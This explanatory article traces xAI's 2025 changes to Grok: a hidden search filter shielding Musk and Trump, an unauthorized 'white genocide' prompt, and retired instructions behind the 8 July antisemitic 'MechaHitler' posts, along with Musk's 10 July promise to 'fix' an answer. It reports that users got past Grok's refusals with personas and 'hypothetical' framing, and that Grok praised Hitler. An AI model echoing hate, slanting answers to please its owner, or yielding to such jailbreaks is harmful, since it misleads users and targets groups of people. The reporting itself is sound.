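# Musk's July 2025 promise to fix Grok's answer on the biggest threat to Western civilization

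## Grok and Musk's complaints about it up to June 2025

On 10 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, named polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's answer then changed to "low fertility rates".

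By July 2025, Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for more than a year and a half, and in June he had promised to retrain it.

### The chatbot and its audience

In April 2023, Musk told Fox News that OpenAI, which he had co-founded and left, was training ChatGPT to be politically correct and to say "untruthful things". He said he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead, a phrase that later became "maximally truth-seeking". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* treats this plan as the foundation of Grok. Musk launched xAI that July, and Grok followed in November. The company has since become part of SpaceX, under another name.

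In that interview, Musk contrasted truthfulness with political correctness, saying that training a model to be politically correct makes it untruthful. He seems to have expected a model without such training to be both truthful and less left-leaning.

When conservatives complained in December 2023 that Grok's answers leaned left, Musk agreed and blamed the internet text it was trained on, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". "Grok will get better," he added, in a post quoted by Musk Watch. A year later, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin gave a more specific explanation, saying that text written by ChatGPT had got into Grok's training data and that xAI was struggling to filter it out.

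People noticed these answers mainly because Grok gave them in public. On X, which xAI acquired in March 2025, anyone can tag @grok under a post and ask "is this accurate?", and the reply appears in the thread, often in under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 of these exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025. Four in five requests were replies inside an existing thread. In about 18% of requests, users asked Grok to verify a claim, and in another 37% they asked for other information. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%. (These shares are based on labels assigned by another language model; two research assistants checked a sample of 500.) Most of the replies reached very few readers, and three quarters of the users tagged Grok only once.

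Still, Grok was often the only fact-check shown with a post. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok gave 30,390 answers, but only 968 of the posts displayed a Community Note, a correction written by volunteers on X. Grok's answers were public on Musk's own platform, so his followers could screenshot any he might dislike and show them to him.

### Four places to change an answer

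In June 2025, an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in American politics since 2016. The answer to such a question depends on choices that a developer makes in four places.

The earliest and largest stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This is where it absorbs material about the Capitol riot and the protests of 2020. Developers can give some sources more weight. OpenAI showed GPT-3 the text of Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets because it considered Wikipedia higher in quality, according to Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*. Grok's training data includes posts from X. To change the answer about violence at this stage, xAI would have to remove or rewrite much of the reporting and research on the subject and then retrain the model. Nick Frosst, a co-founder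 of the AI company Cohere, told CNN that retraining from scratch to remove what Musk dislikes would take a lot of time and money. The result would be "almost certainly worse", Frosst said in Gold, in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, because xAI would be taking out data and putting in a bias. A retrained Grok that searches the web could also still find the reports that xAI had cut.

The next step, post-training, turns the raw model into an assistant with a particular manner and preferences. Human reviewers or other AI systems grade its answers against a manual, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training sets) to make well-graded answers more likely. xAI calls its graders tutors. Business Insider obtained the company's training documents and found that xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", in an investigation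 reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Inside Grok's war on woke*. A tutor following that instruction might mark down an answer that blames the right for most political violence. But Snoswell notes that in the same documents xAI also warned against treating both sides of a debate as having merit when they do not, which could push grades on this question the other way. Post-training requires the graders' labor and a further round of training. Gold reports that it can be faster than full retraining because the model keeps its existing knowledge. The statistics on political violence therefore stay in the model, and post-training changes only how readily it brings them up.

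The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. Editing it requires no training, so it costs almost nothing and takes effect as soon as the company deploys the new text. It is also crude, because the same text precedes every question, whether about baseball or elections. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who told the news site 404 Media that this is how someone would change a bot's output in a great hurry and without regard for the rest of the system.

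The New York Times later tested Grok through xAI's interface for developers, using system prompts that xAI had written at different dates. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Changing the prompt was apparently enough to change the answer. Rewriting a prompt does not alter the trained model underneath the chatbot, and a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the Times's political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

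The last factor is live search, which lets Grok look things up on the web and on X before it answers. The model then reads the text it finds along with the question. Its answer about violence will probably follow a research institute's count of attacks if the search returns one, but it may also follow a partisan's post. A developer can steer this by listing sources to ignore, which takes as little time and money as any other edit to the prompt and doesn't change the trained model. But the developer has less control over search results because the web keeps changing. In July 2025 xAI admitted that a newer model, Grok 4, had searched the internet when asked for its surname and answered "MechaHitler", a name that Grok had given itself in antisemitic posts on 8 July and that had since become a meme. xAI responded by changing the prompt again, according to its statement, which Willison reproduces.

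### February and May 2025

Two scandals in the first half of 2025 came from system prompts. In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder (2025) reported that this was one of Grok's search instructions, so it worked by filtering live search results.

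Babuschkin confirmed the instruction on 23 February. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. "Elon was not involved at any point," Babuschkin added, and he took the episode as a sign that leaving the prompts open to users was working. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, put similar questions to Grok, which replied that yes, Musk "amplifies disinformation". From April onward, however, Grok avoided a direct answer about who spreads the most disinformation on X and described misinformation as departing from the "mainstream narrative", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*.

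For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white farmers are being systematically killed. When a user asked about a baseball pitcher's salary, Grok replied with a paragraph about farm attacks and an anti-apartheid song. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often promoted the claim.

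xAI's explanation came late the next day. At about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company said this violated its policies and had got around its code review, but it did not say who had done it. Grok itself told some users that it had been instructed to accept the genocide as real. That is weak evidence, as Platformer points out, since chatbots readily invent accounts of their own workings. xAI's statement does at least agree with it on the mechanism.

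xAI then promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and a review step that employees could not skip. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and still lists them there. The first published version told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports. Publishing the prompts made later edits to them much easier to trace, but The Decoder cautions that xAI can still alter Grok's behavior on its own servers.

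### The June dispute and the plan to retrain

Early on 14 June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator and former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband. He also badly wounded another legislator and his wife. Within hours Musk wrote on X that "the far left is murderously violent". The suspect turned out to have a list of at least 45 targets, all Democrats. Fast Company (2025) traces xAI's July changes to Grok to the aftermath of this attack.

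Three days later a pseudonymous political account wrote on X that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. Under that post a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok replied that the data suggested right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", citing the January 2021 Capitol riot and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso. It qualified this by saying that left-wing violence was rising but often aimed at property, that reporting might be biased, and that definitions of violence varied.

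"Major fail, as this is objectively false," Musk answered. "Grok is parroting legacy media." He was, he said, "working on it".

Another user then asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk. Grok replied that it did not fully agree, and cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. It attributed these figures to a study in the journal PNAS and to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. On these figures, the right accounts for four times as many incidents and nearly five times as many deaths. But both sides average roughly one death for every three incidents, so the figures support Grok's claim about totals better than its suggestion that a left-wing attack is less likely to kill. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He’s Working to ‘Fix’ Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* prints the whole exchange.

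Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) supports Grok's claim about totals, reporting that right-wing violence has been the more frequent and deadly kind since at least 2001. Gold notes that Grok had drawn on government sources such as the Department of Homeland Security. Musk gave no figures in his post to dispute this. His complaint about "legacy media" fits only part of the answer, which mentioned Reuters but relied more on official and academic counts.

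The exchange took place on Tuesday 17 June, US time. The Independent says the question was asked on Wednesday morning, but Gizmodo reports that it was asked late on Tuesday and shows a screenshot dated the 17th. Czopek dates Musk's post to the 17th as well.

On Friday 20 June Musk criticized Grok again, this time for relying on Rolling Stone and on Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog that he was suing. "Your sourcing is terrible," he wrote. "You are being updated this week." He then announced that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which he thought of calling Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and removing mistakes. The company would then retrain the model on the corrected version, because there was, he wrote, "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, dates the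 post announcing this plan 20 June, while the copy embedded in VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* is dated 21 June, probably because late evening in California is already the next day further east.

Hours later, on 21 June, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies were false. Users claimed that secondhand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths, and some replies amounted to Holocaust denial.

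Musk's plan was an odd response to his complaint. He objected to Grok's sources, which xAI could have changed in an afternoon with a line in the system prompt, but he proposed redoing pre-training, the slowest and most expensive of the available changes. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter in 2022, thought altering the training data would be "fairly expensive" but would not put it past xAI to try. The plan was also circular, because the model that was to correct the record had itself learned from the uncorrected record. Musk's only stated reason to trust its corrections was that it had "advanced reasoning". His advisers may have been less hopeful. A source told CNN that they had warned him Grok "can't just be molded" to his point of view, and that he understood this.

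On 27 June Musk announced that Grok 4 would come out just after the Fourth of July, and xAI released it on 9 July. It seems unlikely that anyone could rewrite a training corpus and train a large model on it in under three weeks. Snoswell, writing after the release, could not establish whether xAI had used even the "divisive facts".

Musk's vow to retrain Grok came out of a dispute about political violence and the sources Grok relied on, not about Western civilization. He made it nineteen or twenty days before the 10 July answer, and Axios quoted it in full on 24 June.

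## The new instructions of early July and the "MechaHitler" posts

Musk wrote on X on Friday 4 July 2025 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users "should notice a difference". He did not say what had changed, but users found differences in Grok's answers over the holiday weekend.

### The weekend of 5 and 6 July

On Saturday a user asked Grok about a viral post claiming that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". Grok explained the phrase by listing "anti-white stereotypes, forced diversity, or historical revisionism". Another user asked whether a particular group was putting such themes into Hollywood films. Grok said yes, and named Jewish executives. Yet on the same day it also wrote that Musk and Trump's cuts to the weather service had contributed to the deaths in that weekend's floods in Texas, adding "Facts over feelings", according to The Verge's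 *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025).

Ha (2025), in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, reported on Sunday that some answers were openly partisan. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When the user asked the same about Republicans, Grok replied that electing more of them "isn't inherently bad". Mowshowitz, who prints the exchange in *No, Grok, No*, thinks someone may have steered Grok's sources on purpose, but allows that Grok may simply have relied on whatever partisan page its search turned up.

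At 7:01 that Sunday evening, Eastern time, xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt. The company told Grok to find sources "representing all parties" for questions about current events, statistics or subjective claims, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Grok did not need to tell the user about this assumption. xAI also told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as long as it could substantiate them well.

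xAI's May prompt had already told Grok not to defer blindly to the media. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, considered the new version more aggressive and dated the change to Monday. The July wording assumes that media reports are slanted, which the May wording had left Grok to judge. The change also fits Musk's complaint in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media".

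The answers about Hollywood came before xAI published these lines, so the published change can explain those answers only if xAI had deployed it before publishing it. xAI may have done so, because it copied its prompts to GitHub by hand (Willison, 2025, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*) and the public version could lag behind the one in use. xAI may also have changed something it never published, such as Grok's search.

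### Tuesday 8 July

On Monday Grok was answering Polish users' political questions in a neutral tone. By Tuesday morning, Central European time, it was joining in obscene abuse of a Polish politician. *MechaHitler*, a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, presents the abusive replies as the first sign that something had changed overnight.

At about 8 a.m. Pacific time, an account named Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. The account was a hoax with a stolen profile picture. When users tagged Grok, it called the supposed author a radical leftist and remarked on her surname: "Every damn time, as they say." The phrase is an antisemitic meme. When users asked what it meant, Grok said the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added a string of stereotypes.

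The posts then got worse. Under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right platform Gab, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem". Grok named Hitler. When someone asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective, Czopek reports. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a character in the video game Wolfenstein, after a user brought up the name. Other users got Grok to write violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and to suggest ways of breaking into his home. According to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025), a letter to Musk from members of Congress, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

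These examples are not a fair sample of what Grok wrote that day, because users had unlimited attempts and shared the worst results. Mowshowitz also notes that a post can contain invisible instructions that don't show up in a screenshot. Grok was inconsistent too, praising Hitler when baited and calling him a genocidal monster in a follow-up. By all reports, the private version of Grok, which people use in its own tab, behaved normally.

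xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. For a while Grok replied only with images, and then it stopped doing that too. In the evening its account announced that xAI was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that day, as Michigan Public reports.

On Wednesday 9 July, Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X without giving a reason, and Musk offered his first explanation of the posts. xAI launched Grok 4 that night.

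### The published prompt and the users

Early press reports blamed the line that xAI had just deleted, which was public and had appeared two days before the posts. In *Grok 4*, Willison (2025) also gave the new lines as his best guess at the cause. In later tests by The New York Times, the 6 July prompt reversed Grok's answer on political violence, which leaves little doubt that the prompt could shift Grok's politics.

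But changing Grok's answer about political violence is a much smaller shift than getting it to praise Hitler. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the same line would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The programmer Ian Bicking objected similarly, in a comment Willison added to his post, that a small edit to the prompt can't push other models into Nazism. If it could push Grok there, Bicking said, xAI had been much looser about safety when it built the model. The timing also makes the published lines an awkward explanation, because by xAI's own dates they had been up for about 31 hours before Grok's behavior changed overnight.

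Musk blamed the users, writing on 9 July: "Grok was too compliant to user prompts. Too eager to please and be manipulated ..." Many of the posts fit this description, including those about Stancil, where users got past an initial refusal by calling the scenario hypothetical. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *@GrokSet*, a study of 182,707 public conversations with Grok from March to early October 2025. Grok generally withstood direct abuse, but users could get past its safety training just by giving it a persona or writing in the tone they wanted back.

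Some posts had no such user behind them. The Steinberg account was baiting people, but its post attacked white children. Grok seems to have added the remark about Jewish surnames itself, and people asked it to elaborate only afterwards. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* also mentions antisemitic comments that appeared without any clear prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the claim that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified", in a report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Musk's explanation also doesn't account for why Grok was so much more compliant on Tuesday than on Monday. According to PC Gamer, he later blamed "a system prompt regression", which at least points to a change on xAI's side.

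### xAI's explanation of 12 July

xAI described that change in a long statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates to late Friday night, 11 July, and CNN to early Saturday. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI wrote, the company had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares what the model receives before it answers. The update unexpectedly attached a set of deprecated instructions, ones that xAI had retired, to the bot's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until the shutdown. xAI said that this was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using Grok was affected.

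The timing is consistent with the update having caused the strange Polish replies. When it is 11 p.m. in California it is 8 a.m. in Warsaw, so the replies would have begun just after the update. The private Grok's normal behavior is also consistent with this, since the update changed only the bot on X.

xAI ran tests called ablations to find out which of the old instructions had caused the hateful replies, and it blamed three lines. In the simplest form of ablation, the tester gives the model a thread that produced a hateful reply, with all the instructions in place, then removes one line and runs the same thread again. If the hateful reply disappears, that line was contributing to it.

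One instruction told Grok to "tell it like it is" and that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A model trained as an assistant normally avoids insinuations about Jewish surnames because they are offensive, but this instruction makes offending people look like part of the job. Grok's defense of the Steinberg post, "truth ain't always comfy", is in the same spirit.

Another line told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and to "reflect that in your response". Under Torba's post, this meant answering a far-right audience in that audience's manner. xAI acknowledged that the line made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread. This would also explain the inconsistency in Grok's replies about Hitler, since they would depend on who was asking.

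The last line told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the post had already said. According to xAI, the line led Grok to set aside its "core values" to hold a user's interest. The ban on repetition may have made things worse, although xAI doesn't discuss this, because if a thread already hinted at something antisemitic, Grok could add something new by saying it outright.

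By Tuesday afternoon X was full of screenshots of Grok praising Hitler, and Grok's live search may have returned them. 80,000 Hours suggests that these results reinforced the persona, though nobody outside xAI knows how the bot used its searches. Wyatt Walls, an experienced tester of language models whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that a couple of days earlier xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious with X posts and search results. If the search results did reinforce the persona, this deliberate change may have made the accidental one more harmful.

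xAI's account is the best of the explanations on offer, mainly because it accounts for the sudden change overnight. It doesn't cover the weekend, however. Grok gave its answer about Jewish executives more than two days before the update. And an ablation compares prompts while the model stays the same, so it can show which lines set off the behavior but not why this model reacted to them so badly. Bicking's objection applies to the old instructions as much as to the published ones.

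### Was it Grok 4?

Some outsiders suspected that the model had changed after all. Walls proposed that xAI had quietly switched the bot on X to Grok 4 before the official launch. He pointed to an answer about Jeffrey Epstein in which Grok spoke in the first person as if it were Musk, according to Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* After the launch, users found that Grok 4 often searched for Musk's posts before giving its own opinion on a controversial subject. Both behaviors suggest that the model confuses itself with Musk. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for a quiet release over the weekend "decent".

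One odd answer is weak evidence, though, and a weekend release would not explain why the worst posts began on Tuesday. The theory works better as an addition to xAI's account than as an alternative. Instructions that xAI wrote for an older model might have had much stronger effects on a newer one. xAI's statement doesn't quite rule this out, because xAI said only that the update was independent of the model, not which model it meant.

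Others suspected that training was the cause. Mowshowitz's default assumption was that xAI had fine-tuned Grok (trained it further on selected examples) and that this had gone wrong. He mentions research on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. Musk had asked for "divisive facts" in June, which makes the suspicion understandable, but nobody has shown that xAI trained Grok on the replies.

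### The origin of the old instructions

xAI never said who had written the deprecated instructions, when, or why it had retired them. Part of the set is familiar. The sentence "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" appears word for word in the prompt that xAI published in May, as TechYes quotes it. But Willison found that the line about not being afraid to offend was nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Either xAI used it before it began publishing them, or it used or tested the line without publishing it.

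That line closely resembles the one xAI added on 6 July. Both direct Grok to worry less about political correctness, and the main difference is that the published 6 July line requires claims to be well substantiated. The update may well have been an accident, but someone at xAI had at some point written an instruction with much the same aim and no requirement for substantiation. This was the third time in five months that xAI had traced an embarrassing political answer to a change that the company as a whole had not intended.

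On 21 July, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues wrote to xAI asking what tests it ran before updating Grok and whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism. In its statement, xAI describes extensive testing of new models and of the bot, but does not say whether the 7 July update went through any of it. It also does not explain why the round-the-clock monitoring team promised in May let the bot run for 16 hours.

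Outsiders could not check the ablations, because xAI published neither the test threads nor the results and had deleted many of the original posts. For a while, anyone with developer access could have tried the old instructions on Grok 3, but without the bot's search and surrounding code. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Grok 3 can no longer be queried.

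## The answer of 10 July, Musk's reply and the order of events

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of Wednesday 9 July 2025, a day after the "MechaHitler" posts. At the launch Musk predicted that Grok would discover useful new technologies no later than the following year, and perhaps new physics. Users started testing the new model at once.

An X user called "rationale" asked Grok what was "currently the biggest threat to western civilisation" and how it would mitigate it. Grok named "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation", which it described as an internal threat to "democracy, rule of law, social cohesion, and shared values". It wrote that climate change and AI were also severe threats but more external or further off, and that polarization makes the West less able to deal with them collectively. Grok therefore called polarization "the foundational threat",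 according to The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His ‘Idiotic’ New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* (2025).

According to Latin Times (2025), Grok's proposed remedies were to teach people media and digital literacy, strengthen democratic institutions and dialogue, address the root causes of polarization, and monitor misinformation as it arises. Grok also recommended regulating social media and AI platforms, and Musk owned one of each.

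"Sorry for this idiotic response," Musk wrote on X. "Will fix in the morning." He did not explain why he considered the response idiotic. In later accounts, including one by New England Public Media (2025), he promises to fix it "by morning", which is a slightly earlier deadline than the one he gave.

Much of the coverage also shortened Grok's answer. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) gives the threat as "misinformation", as does the opening of The Daily Beast's article. But Grok had named polarization as the threat, fueled by misinformation. The difference matters politically because people of any party can worry about a divided society, while arguments about misinformation tend to be about who is spreading it. 80,000 Hours reports that Grok also named Trump as a threat, but in The Daily Beast's account he comes up only through the sources,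 which included books about his "unpredictable" leadership.

The user probably asked Grok the question in its own tab or app and then posted the answer. According to 80,000 Hours, xAI had not yet restored the Grok bot on X, and the user's post, as Latin Times reproduces it, does not tag @grok. If the user did ask in the tab or app, the answer came from the private service, which had behaved normally on 8 July, rather than the bot that had praised Hitler.

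### What Grok's sources put first

Grok's answer cited two published reports, Ian Bremmer's list of top risks for 2025 and the World Economic Forum's yearly report on global risks, along with government assessments from the first half of the year. Readers can check the two reports but not the assessments, which the answer didn't name.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* draws on two surveys. For the main one, the Forum questioned over 900 experts, policymakers and industry leaders. They judged the severity of global risks over one, two and ten years, as the sustainability think tank IISD explains, and ranked a different risk first for each period.

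For 2025, 23% of respondents chose armed conflict, more than chose any other risk. Misinformation and disinformation came fourth, and societal polarization fifth with 6%. In the ranking for the two years to 2027, misinformation was first and polarization fourth. Both rankings are in the opening chapter, *Global Risks 2025* (2025). Extreme weather led the ten-year ranking, according to the Forum's press summary, *The Global Risks Report 2025, 20th Edition* (2025).

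The user asked about the biggest threat "currently", so the one-year ranking fits the question best. In that ranking, misinformation and polarization together are well below war. Grok seems to have taken misinformation, which came first in the two-year ranking, joined it to polarization, which came fourth, and made polarization the main threat.

These respondents were also judging risks to the whole world. The Forum's other survey comes closer to a question about the West. Between April and August 2024, the Forum asked over 11,000 people, mostly business executives judging by the survey's title, which five risks were most likely to pose "the biggest threat to your country in the next two ...". Economic downturn came first in the United States and the United Kingdom. Misinformation was sixth in the United States, fourth in Germany and in the top five in Canada. Respondents in rich countries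 were generally more worried about it than those in poor ones, which gives Grok's answer some support. Still, executives will naturally think of recessions, which nobody would call a threat to civilization, and they were answering a different question from the user's.

Bremmer's list supports Grok's answer even less, since neither misinformation nor polarization is among its ten risks. Bremmer, a political scientist, founded the consultancy Eurasia Group and wrote the list with its chairman, Cliff Kupchan. *Top Risks 2025* (Eurasia Group, 2025) forecasts political risks for a single year, and Eurasia Group describes it as a help to investors and companies as well as the public. The top risk is "The G-Zero wins", meaning a world in which no country or group of countries is willing and able to keep order. The second is the "Rule of Don", the weakening of checks on Trump's power, and the third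 is a breakdown in relations between the United States and China.

The "Rule of Don" arguably overlaps in part with Grok's answer, since both describe a threat to the rule of law, but Bremmer and Kupchan trace that threat to one president and his loyalists and add that "Democracy itself will not be threatened." They also list the breakup of European cohesion among their "red herrings", popular worries they consider unlikely to cause much trouble that year.

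Grok's own argument for putting polarization first was that a divided society handles every other threat worse. That is reasonable, but the same argument could put other risks first, such as war or inequality. The Forum's respondents saw inequality of income and wealth as the most central and interconnected risk, able both to trigger other risks and to result from them. The argument needs a comparison of how much each risk worsens the others, and the published parts of Grok's answer don't include one.

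A fair summary of these sources would have been that many experts expect misinformation to do serious harm within two years and rank polarization not far behind. Grok used them to name the biggest threat to the West "as of July 10, 2025", though both came out in January.

### Why a chatbot would answer this way

Grok 4 works through a question in steps and can search as it goes. A search for the biggest current threat will easily turn up annual risk reports, because their publishers write them to answer roughly that question and news outlets cover them heavily. The headline of the Forum's press summary lists "Disinformation" among the top threats. IISD's article opens by calling misinformation the top risk, although it keeps the qualifier "over the next two years". A model or a journalist can easily lose such a qualifier when condensing several pages into one answer.

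The model then has to reconcile lists that disagree. War, climate, recession and a lack of world leadership don't combine naturally into one threat, but "polarization fueled by misinformation" sounds like a possible cause of several of them. Grok's reliance on institutions whose members worry about trust in institutions would be enough to produce this answer, even if no one at xAI had given it a political opinion. A model that had searched for population forecasts might well have given a different answer just as confidently.

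AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions by asking it "Should we colonize Mars?" Oddly, the 10 July answer shows no sign of this habit, at least in the sources that the press quoted. Either Grok did not search for Musk's views this time, or it found them and gave them little weight.

### What Musk would have answered

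The Daily Beast said it was unclear what answer Musk would have preferred, since he had named several threats himself. He returned most often to falling birth rates. "A collapsing birth rate is the biggest danger civilization faces by far," he wrote in 2022, as Fortune (2024) reports. He later told Fox News that civilization "will disappear" unless birth rates change, according to NewsNation's *Musk says ‘civilization will disappear’ unless birth rates change*. In the same interview, he worried about the strength of America, which he called the column holding up Western civilization.

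In February 2025, though, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". He said people should care about others but argued that some were exploiting this instinct, citing California's health coverage for undocumented immigrants (Wolf, *Elon Musk wants to save Western civilization from empathy*). The Daily Beast reports that he also cited Democratic state judges. In 2014, in a clip that 80,000 Hours replays, Musk guessed that humanity's biggest existential threat was probably AI.

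These answers are less inconsistent than they look, because a weakness is not quite the same as a threat, and a threat to humanity is not necessarily one to the West in particular. But they show how much the question leaves open. Anyone answering it has to decide what Western civilization consists of, how far ahead to look, and whether a likely harm counts for more than an unlikely catastrophe.

Grok's answer was based on a view of Western civilization as a set of political institutions and shared values, and it covered the next few years. Polarization is a strong candidate for the biggest threat on that basis. Someone who thinks of a civilization as a people and culture that continue over generations will reach a different answer. If women have 1.5 children on average and about 2.1 would keep the population stable, then without migration each generation is roughly 70% the size of the last.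 This makes little difference by 2027, but after three generations the youngest generation is about a third the size of the original one. A survey can't settle whether that is worse than a bitterly divided democracy.

The best criticism of the 10 July answer is therefore that Grok presented a value judgment as an analytical finding. It could have named the main candidates and explained the assumptions behind each. The same criticism would apply to a confident answer of "low fertility", which Grok reportedly gave afterwards, and to most of Musk's statements on the subject.

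Musk may have objected to the word "misinformation" in particular. *Cutting out the middleman?* (2026), a study of about 500 of his posts on journalism, shows that he uses the idea himself but accuses news organizations of it. In his posts about "the media" in general, disinformation and propaganda made up 24.5% of the themes, bias and lack of credibility 23.9%, and X as an alternative to the media 22.3%. He would presumably have liked an answer that blamed legacy media for misleading people, but Grok proposed regulating the platforms he was promoting as the solution.

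### Was it a prelude to "MechaHitler"?

The "MechaHitler" posts came before Grok gave the answer that Musk disliked and promised to fix. People sometimes remember the fix as the cause of those posts, but it could not have caused them.

| Date in 2025 (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | Musk calls Grok's answer on political violence "objectively false" and says he is working on it |
| 20–21 June | Musk announces a plan to rewrite Grok's training data |
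| 6 July | xAI publishes the "politically incorrect" instruction |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update attaches retired instructions to the bot on X |
| 8 July | Grok writes the "MechaHitler" posts, and xAI disables the bot |
| 9 July, evening | xAI launches Grok 4 |
| 10 July | Grok names polarization as the biggest threat, and Musk promises a fix |

The posts came two days before Musk's promise, so the promise cannot have caused them. Reports from the time confirm the order. Mowshowitz published an account of the posts on 9 July, noting that Grok 4 was due out that night, and Michigan Public reported on them the same day. Latin Times and The Daily Beast both placed Musk's reply after the posts in their early coverage of it.

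The confusion is easy to understand, because Musk had already promised to fix Grok in June, when the subject was political violence and Gizmodo put "Fix" in its headline. Someone who connects that promise with the better-known question about civilization will get the order of events wrong. Later summaries don't do much to clarify the order. New England Public Media's summary from October 2025 goes straight from Musk's promise to the new answer about fertility, without dating either or mentioning the 8 July posts.

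A weaker version of the story fits the dates, because Musk's June complaints and the instructions of 6 July both came before the posts. Critics had also noticed the rightward tilt before the worst exchanges of 8 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez published an article about users' complaints at 10:53 a.m. Eastern time that day, a few minutes before the hoax account "Cindy Steinberg" began those exchanges.

Musk's complaints in June came before the posts, but that doesn't prove they caused them. xAI blamed the posts on the retired instructions, and nobody outside the company knows how old those instructions were. If they were older than the June dispute, Musk's complaints that month did not produce them, although his general wish for a less "woke" Grok may have. If someone wrote them in late June and xAI then shelved them, the complaints would look much more like a cause.

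### The lesson 80,000 Hours draws

80,000 Hours gets the order of events right and uses it for a different criticism. In its video, it treats Musk's promise of 10 July as evidence that he had learned nothing. By that day at the latest, according to the video, xAI had traced the "MechaHitler" posts to the accidental instructions. His company therefore knew, or was about to know, that a few lines of text could make Grok go badly wrong, yet he was promising another overnight change to its politics. The presenter says it was as though Musk had forgotten that an attempt to remove "the exact same behavior" had backfired a few months earlier.

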